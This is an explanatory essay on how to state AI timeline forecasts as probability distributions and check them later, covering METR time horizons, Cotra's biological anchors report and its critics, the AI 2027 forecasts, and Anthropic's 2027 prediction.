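# Stating numerical guesses about AI timelines and tracking progress against them

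## What is a timeline guess, and how do you read one?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Forecasters call that level, or the event that marks it, the milestone. A milestone can be narrow, such as completing half of a set of programming tasks, or broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in one common definition means a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. A stated guess is a published estimate with a number attached, whether the number came from a detailed model or a quick judgment.

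People have been making such guesses since the first computers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* starts with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected that by 2000 a computer's answers would be indistinguishable from a person's. It also lists Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Nobody systematically tracked most of the early guesses, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still counts a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

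### A date stands for a spread of dates

A forecaster who answers "2030" usually thinks other years are possible too. The date summarizes a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each period in which the milestone might arrive, with the chances adding up to 100%. Here is an invented example of a distribution from a forecast made on 1 January 2027.

| Milestone arrives in | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
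|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032 | 6% | 66% |
| 2033 | 5% | 71% |
| 2034 | 4% | 75% |
| 2035–2039 | 11% | 86% |
| 2040–2049 | 8% | 94% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 6% | – |

The modal date is the single most likely one, here 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The right-hand column passes 50% during 2030 (around October, if that year's ten percentage points are spread evenly), so the median is two years after the mode. The median is also the 50th percentile, and other percentiles work the same way. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by the 10th percentile, here the end of 2027, and a 90% chance by the 90th, roughly the end of 2044. Forecasters often publish these two dates with the median and call the range between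 them an 80% interval, or 80% CI, because it contains 80% of the probability.

So "2028", "2030" and "probably between the end of 2027 and 2044" are all fair summaries of the same opinion. The mode, or most likely year, is the easiest to misread. Here it is 2028, yet the forecaster still sees a 72% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year. There is no average date, because the forecaster gives some probability to the milestone never being reached.

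The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. A milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive almost arbitrarily late, and this long tail of late dates pulls the median later. When a reader asked AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about its numbers, it gave another reason. Growth in computing power and research staff is projected to slow in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

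People have publicly confused this group's mode with its median. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. By then its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for the "intelligence explosion" (AI progress running away once AIs do the research) from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admits, because it would have been annoying to change. Co-author Eli Lifland gave much the same account in a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

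Several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, then reported that the group had pushed its date back. They had compared the old mode, 2027, with the central output of a new model, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A like-for-like comparison uses medians, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. That is a real delay, but much shorter than the nearly four years between 2027 and December 2030. The group concedes that the mistake was easy to make because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

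A forecaster can run a timeline model once, using the median value of every input, to get a single date. Or they can run it thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its range (a Monte Carlo simulation), and take the median of the resulting dates. The two methods can give noticeably different answers. Suppose a milestone needs two stages of work, one after the other, each with a median of one year and a long tail of possible delay. Adding the medians gives two years, but the median of the total is longer, because an early finish in one stage saves less than a year while a bad delay can add several.

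### Time horizons and doubling times

Many guesses since 2025 rely on the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures. For example, one of METR's software tasks is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from a few example files. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes, or about an hour. If an AI succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length, and at fewer of the longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

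A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the figure as the time an AI can work on its own, since AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To get the number, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, the shortest a matter of seconds and the longest about 30 hours. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by people with relevant skills, and had each AI try each task about eight times. For every AI they then fitted a curve:

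p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%. For the AIs in the paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so "a one-hour time horizon" is ambiguous unless the percentage is given.

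The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the best horizon is 15 minutes and the doubling time is seven months, the horizon will be 30 minutes after seven months and an hour after fourteen. After m months, a quantity with a doubling time of D months will be 2^(m/D) times its starting value. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading AIs doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds with GPT-2 to 110 minutes with OpenAI's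 o3.

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time closer to 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Halving the doubling time raises growth from 3.3 times a year to about ten times a year. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 12 hours by February 2026. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

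### Where the number comes from

Two forecasters can give the same date after doing very different amounts of work. A gut guess takes the least work. The forecaster thinks about the question and names a date or a probability. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave something like a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, which seems to be a gut guess. Someone making a gut guess may have read all the existing models, but nobody else can retrace how they got the number.

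A trend extrapolation extends a trend in past measurements into the future. Kwa and colleagues did this with their own data and projected that AIs would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it takes judgement to choose which past period to extrapolate from and to decide whether the trend will continue.

A forecaster who uses a model breaks the question into parts, puts a number or a range on each, and computes a date. The parts need not include a trend in AI ability. In January 2023, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts, including one from Tom Davidson's model, which treats past AI research as a run of failed trials and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. Its median date was after 2100. Ajeya Cotra's model instead estimated how much computing power it would take to match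 a brain and when someone could afford it, and gave 2052. Both forecasts are old now, but the gap between them shows how much the date depends on the choice of model.

An "all things considered" forecast adjusts the models' outputs, by judgement, for what the models leave out. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the document behind the dates in *AI 2027*, compares these forecasts with the model outputs for one milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs. The table gives medians with 80% intervals as of April 2025. The last column combines the forecasts of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

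| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The first row is an extrapolation with additions, such as a chance that the doublings get faster. For the second, the forecasters estimated when AI would max out RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and then added time for each gap between the test and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made feedback.

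The answer depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave 2027 with one set of inputs and 2032 with another. Even where the medians agree, as in the first row, the inputs may differ. The method in that row needs an estimate of the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. These are gut guesses too, only about smaller questions. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters described the forecast as relying "substantially on intuitive judgment". A model still has the advantage that a critic can find the input they disagree with, change it and see how the date changes.

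Lifland's all-things-considered median was two to three years later than the models' because Lifland thought the models might be wrong or missing something. Such adjustments can go in either direction. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, was about a year and a half later than the output of the group's newer model. Lifland's median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, on the grounds that the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

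Forecasters sometimes adjust the spread as much as the median. In a mid-2026 update from AI Futures Project, one forecaster found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60%. The group's forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments or companies to slow development would need to push the dates later.

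### A guess to work with

Most people who wonder about AI timelines have no forecasting model and don't plan to build one. In March 2025, when the best 50% time horizon was about one hour, such a person might have written, "Within 2.5 years, by September 2027, an AI will complete half of the software tasks that take a person 40 hours."

This invented example is a gut guess. The forecaster has given one date and no percentiles, so a reader cannot yet tell whether the forecaster means September 2027 as the most likely date or the median.

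## Why write down a number instead of saying "I don't know"?

The forecaster in that example had little to go on in March 2025 and could have answered "I don't know". One reason to write down a number anyway is that people misremember what they expected. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Afterward, they asked the same students to recall their probabilities. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

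People who don't write down their opinions about AI will probably find it easy to believe they saw events coming, whatever has happened by 2028, so they won't find out how good their judgement was.

Writing the opinion down in words only partly helps, because people can take the same words to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant and was startled to hear 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

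Terms for AI timelines have the same weakness, and their meanings also change over time. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has pointed out that "short timelines" used to mean human-level AI in something like 10 to 20 years. Many people with "long timelines" now expect it within that range.

Saying 63% rather than "about 60%" can make a forecast more accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts into coarse categories, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use, consistently made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

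For example, the official category "likely" covers 55% to 80%. Suppose that when a forecaster says 78%, the event happens 78% of the time. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. Replacing 78% with the middle of the category, 67.5%, adds (0.78 − 0.675)², or about 0.011, which increases the error by roughly 6%.

The tournament's forecasters could practise on many questions, most of which were resolved within months. An AI timeline is usually a single question that won't be resolved for years. So the study is a good reason to write "60%" instead of "likely", but a weak reason to write "December 2030" instead of "around 2030".

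Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through the spreadsheet behind Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which had a median around 2050, changing every input that looked wrong, and getting a median of about 2030. The twenty-year gap came from those inputs. The report is also the favourite example of people who think such forecasts should not be published at all.

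### How the biological anchors report reached 2050

Cotra wrote the report in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander adds in his essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) that such a model would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

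The report treats computing power as the main obstacle and counts it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Let R be the number of FLOP that training would take with the methods of 2020. The model becomes affordable in the first year when

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ R ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

Nobody knew R, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She considered several possible answers, which she called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The table is based on Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

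| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
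| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The more experience this takes, the more computation learning from each change requires.

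Cotra estimated the rest of the formula by extending trends. She assumed that better methods would halve the required computation about every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

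In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important reason was that she had been picturing a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, and now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the same post she called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise". She suspected she was updating too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable.

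### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the report should not have produced a date. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky grants that one can predict that AGI will eventually arrive, because brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it, but doubts that one can predict the year. People foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons without knowing when they would come, and Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody gets such timing right until about two years before, and often not even then.

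On this view, how much computation evolution used has no useful connection to how much an engineer will need, and averaging several such figures doesn't create one. Caveats don't fix this, because a long, careful report gains authority from its length and readers still remember 2050. Yudkowsky thinks an honest tally of the uncertainties should have led Cotra to discard the calculation. Years later he summed up his reply to her as "you don't know, I don't know", adding that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

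*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post, argues that rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If five inputs are multiplied together, and each is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But this only works when the estimator has a fair idea of every input, because if one of them could be wrong by any amount, the answer could be too.

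The post takes the evolution anchor as a sign that Cotra was in this situation. The calculation treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, and according to the post, the computation in worms' nervous systems obviously has no bearing on how to build AI. Alexander argues in defence that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The post answers with an imaginary economist whose growth forecast includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens. These might cancel out too, but you would stop trusting the economist's other numbers.

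A commenter on the post worked in 2015 for a company that wanted to know how large the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter reported that spread, gave no estimate, and wrote a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. This seems a good use of "I don't know", though the size of the spread is itself a number, and probably the most useful one in the commenter's report.

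### What the report got wrong

Six years after the report, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compared its inputs with what had happened since. Cotra had come fairly close on spending and on the price of computing. Her big mistake was assuming that methods would improve by roughly 30% a year, when later estimates from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%, a tripling. Together with a few smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

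An error in the assumed growth rate of training compute compounds over time. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 takes about 21 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Starting from 2020, the first rate gives 2041 and the second gives 2031, before counting the slowdown that Cotra expected later.

The estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a transformative model nobody has built. Even the study's rate works out to a gain of only about 68% a year. Alexander's explanation is that image classification was an easy task with most of the improvements already made, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra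 had warned readers that this was the one of her four main inputs she had thought about least.

*Open Thread 422*, a follow-up on Alexander's blog, describes a possible second large error, pointed out by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had guessed that the methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer whatever the state of machine learning.

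Alexander takes the episode as encouraging. The analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. On this reading, the model's structure was sound and one bad input spoiled the result. The recalculation does show that the model could have given a better answer. But the better figures come from 2020 to 2025, and Cotra could not have looked them up, so it doesn't show that someone using the model in 2020 would have got one.

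A reader of the review suggested that Cotra may have started with the date. If she had put in faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked respectable again. Alexander doubts this because there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress for her to choose from. The reader replied that her 2022 update shortened the timeline in about five ways without simply raising that input, so she could have adjusted others. Nobody outside can tell whether she chose the date first.

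It is also too early to say how wrong the 2050 date was. The error measured so far is in an input to the forecast, not in the date itself. The judgement that 2050 is too late rests on newer forecasts, and partly on how the milestone is defined. The report's formal definition requires AI that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year, and one defender still puts the median date for that around 2045.

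### Did publishing it help?

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors report. He still finds it useful because he never needed it to pick the right year. Many people in 2020 assumed that transformative AI would not arrive until the next century, if it was possible at all, and the report gave them a reason to think it would more likely arrive in this one. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions the report does not make. For example, the report estimates when brute-force training of one huge model would become affordable, as a loose upper limit on how long the wait for AI could be, but it does not assume that AI will actually arrive that way.

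Kokotajlo regards his later forecasts as building on Cotra's. Yudkowsky finds this strange and asks why forecasters don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answers that playing with the model changed his intuition, though he agrees that intuition still plays a central role. Cotra's framework has lasted. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project's original AI Futures Model also estimated how much effective compute its milestone required, but used time horizons as the anchor instead of brains.

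When someone says "I don't know" instead of giving a number, others may still infer one from their bets and public remarks. Yudkowsky had a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether humanity would survive to 2030, and had publicly suggested that young children might not live to see kindergarten. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity, and argued that this would look worse than Cotra's forecast if such AI came after 2037. But nobody can hold Yudkowsky to that median, because he never stated it.

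Yudkowsky's critics could show where Cotra went wrong only because she had published her inputs. Yudkowsky was still right about the direction of the error, and about how a long report can give a weak guess too much authority. Saying "I don't know" avoids that second problem, because nobody mistakes it for research.

### False precision

The same dispute arose in 2025 over the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the models' code and found far less evidence in them than their presentation suggested.

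The main target was one of the curves for extending time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for that one and the endless series of doublings after it is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

So the projected horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When someone set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Titotal acknowledged that the curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, but then the forecasters needed evidence for that particular shape. To show how little METR's measurements constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them.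 Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one projected an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The write-up also did not match the code. It described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, to estimate when AI would max it out, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that the fitted curve had informed those judgements and promised to make this clear.

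Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and admitted that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model well. But they held firm on the main question, arguing that some very important factors, such as how much AI will speed up AI research, have hardly any data, and that leaving them out is also a guess. Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and asked what better one titotal would use to make decisions.

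To titotal, this was the wrong question, because people can choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid ones that would fail badly if the forecast were wrong. Lifland mostly agreed, but thought it was hard to choose such plans without at least a rough idea of how likely different futures are. Other commenters pointed out that a bad model can be worse than none. They mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other economists found a spreadsheet error in it.

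I think the charge of false precision is fair when applied to the presentation. A reader who sees simulations and probability curves will assume they rest on more data than they do. A gut guess such as "within 2.5 years" doesn't have this problem, because it is plainly a guess. Publishing did help expose the errors, though. In July 2025, Lifland moved the median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the group's timelines work.

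### Does the date change what anyone should do?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that timelines get far more attention than they deserve. In her view, people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close. She argues that a good plan should work whether AI arrives sooner or later than expected, and that a strategy that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. She has also seen people treat the median forecast as a deadline and abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker, worse ones.

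After moving her median estimate for transformative AI ten years earlier, Cotra wasn't sure how much the change mattered for decisions. In theory it meant shifting money from other risks to AI, but a shortage of people to find and assess grants was already limiting spending. She expected the biggest practical effect to be that she would press harder when recruiting.

But the mistake Elmore describes comes from reading a median as a deadline, and using more of the distribution avoids it. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, used to think there was no time left to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now estimates about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Whether that is enough depends on the alternatives, but the loss had felt much larger when he thought only that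 AI was coming soon.

Forecasts can also matter to people who have not made up their minds. One of Elmore's critics argued that empirical work on timelines had drawn governments' attention to AI when they could have focused on many other problems. Elmore doubts that dates are a good way to draw attention, because they frighten people and lead them to quibble about the forecast.

### Who pays for a wrong date?

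Forecasters seem to risk little. A bold date attracts attention when it comes out and makes its author look prescient if it proves right, but most people forget it if it proves wrong. A forecaster can also avoid admitting a mistake by arguing that the AI that arrived, or failed to, wasn't what they meant by AGI.

The harm from a missed date may fall on people other than the forecaster. Ord worries that when a well-known year passes quietly, the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI, including people who never endorsed the date. He notes that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about the title of *AI 2027*, which he thought sacrificed credibility for short-term attention, to the detriment of others.

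These are good reasons to be careful about headlines, but vagueness would make the first problem worse. Nobody can penalise a forecaster for saying "soon". Someone who expects AI within a few years and gives a probability lets others correct them, and also gives fair warning if they turn out to be right. Forecasters do need to state their uncertainty along with the number, though. Ord suggests telling general audiences something like this: leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030, and think it will probably come before 2040.

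### Broad timelines

Ord's position is between Cotra's and Yudkowsky's. He states numbers, but wants most people to have "broad timelines", a wide distribution instead of a short or a long forecast. As of 2026, his median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

One argument for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and it takes a lot of confidence to assume that everyone who disagrees with you is mistaken. Another is that the experts' own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the forecast of his that Ord cites, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculates that this forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and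 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring nearly two thirds of the probability.

Ord argues that uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever plausible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, since that may not happen until the AI is here. He wants them to prepare much more for an early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake and neglect work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. By 2035 the leading companies, the governments and the technology could all be different, which would make plans that depend on today's details less useful.

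Some readers accept the wide range and still want most people to focus on the near term. One gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argues that early arrival is more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. A distribution can't settle this disagreement, because it is about where work does the most good.

### Can evidence contradict a wide range?

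A forecast that covers a century may seem too safe to be worth making. Transformative AI could arrive in 2035, 2060 or 2110 and still fall inside Ord's interval. Within most readers' lifetimes, only a very early arrival could fall outside it.

The range still commits him to probabilities along the way, and these can do better or worse than someone else's. Suppose Ord's forecast and the invented distribution in the previous section's table were about the same milestone. The table gives a 52% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and Ord about 20%. A reader who starts out trusting both equally should shift as follows:

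| By the end of 2030 | Chance under the table | Chance under Ord's range | Trust in Ord's range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone has arrived | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| It has not arrived | 48% | 80% | 63% |

The last column is Ord's figure divided by the sum of the two figures. Neither outcome proves anyone wrong, but both usefully change the reader's view. The calculation would be impossible if Ord had said "I don't know" instead of giving a range.

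A wide forecast can be tested sooner if the forecaster also writes down the estimates behind it. Cotra's ran from 2031 at the 10th percentile to beyond 2100 at the 90th, so testing it by arrival date alone could have taken most of the century. But she had also given a specific figure for how fast methods would improve, and within about five years the measurements were far from it. In the meantime, Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the safety group Apollo Research, had noticed that her model was overconfident because it used fixed values for inputs like this one.

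## What must a guess specify so that it can later be checked?

The invented guess from March 2025 was that by September 2027 an AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 40 hours. This gives a milestone and a date, but suppose a company announces in September 2027 that its newest model has reached the milestone. The company picked the tasks and spent a million dollars running the model on each one, and nobody outside the company has tried the model. Because the forecaster never said whether such a result would count, they can now choose whichever answer looks better.

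To prevent this, a guess needs six parts.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Milestone | "AI will transform programming" cannot fail, because nobody knows what to look for. |
| Resolution criteria | Two honest people look at the same model and disagree about whether it has succeeded. |
| Date | "Soon" is never late. |
| Probability | Readers can't tell whether a miss is a serious error or the ordinary result of a 30% forecast. |
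| Conditions | The forecaster can blame a miss on a new law or a recession. |
| Judge | The forecaster marks their own work. |

The milestone is probably the hardest part to get right. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, recommends milestones that are clear, reflect real effects on the world, measure the ability of interest directly, and can't be met by a fluke. Many famous milestones don't meet these criteria. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without being able to practise law. "An AI writes a published book" came true in 1984, when a publisher released a collection of odd prose by a simple program called Racter as a novelty.

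Real work makes a better test than exams, but it changes as AI improves. The essay considers measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could handle. But once AIs can handle the easy requests, people will use them to do so and only the hard ones will stay open, so the share would remain near zero however good AI became. The author thinks only two of the essay's proposed milestones meet every requirement: acing the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

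### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote in the announcement on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use any interface available to a person working at a computer. They would also work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

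Readers have interpreted the comparison with Nobel laureates in different ways. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones, included Anthropic's in a list for 2027. A commenter objected that it sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, while Anthropic had only described tasks lasting weeks at most.

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make the prediction checkable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out what Greenblatt thinks powerful AI would be able to automate:

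- **AI research.** AIs could advance the field, with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- **Other research and development.** In most relevant fields, AIs could do virtually all the remote work of any one company or laboratory, though there might not be enough computing power to do this everywhere at once.
- **White-collar work.** AIs could do the vast majority of jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

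The list is about what AIs could do if companies used them this way and regulators allowed it, so a judge would not have to wait for mass layoffs.

Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year but would accept the first six. Anthropic's prediction is clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously can't do any of the things it describes. The result would be less clear if AIs could by then automate AI research but not most office jobs. Greenblatt treats automating AI research as the minimum the prediction requires, and expects people at AI companies to be able to judge fairly easily whether AIs can do it. Other people may have to wait, since Anthropic did not predict that the system would be on sale.

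Anthropic could also dispute the list. Greenblatt inferred it largely from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay describes millions of copies of an AI model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but the four properties Anthropic listed in March 2025 include neither the number of copies nor their speed.

The probability is just as unclear. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but in the submission Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is compatible with 25% and also omits the word "early". In the same document, Anthropic wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt interpreted the prediction as about 50% for early 2027, and gave a personal estimate of 6%.

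The probability behind a guess affects how much anyone should learn from a miss. Suppose a reader starts out trusting Anthropic and Greenblatt equally, and powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027. The reader's trust in Anthropic should fall from 50% to 44% if the company meant a 25% chance of arrival by then, to 35% if it meant 50%, and to 18% if it meant 80%. Anthropic gave no number, so the reader can't tell which of these applies.

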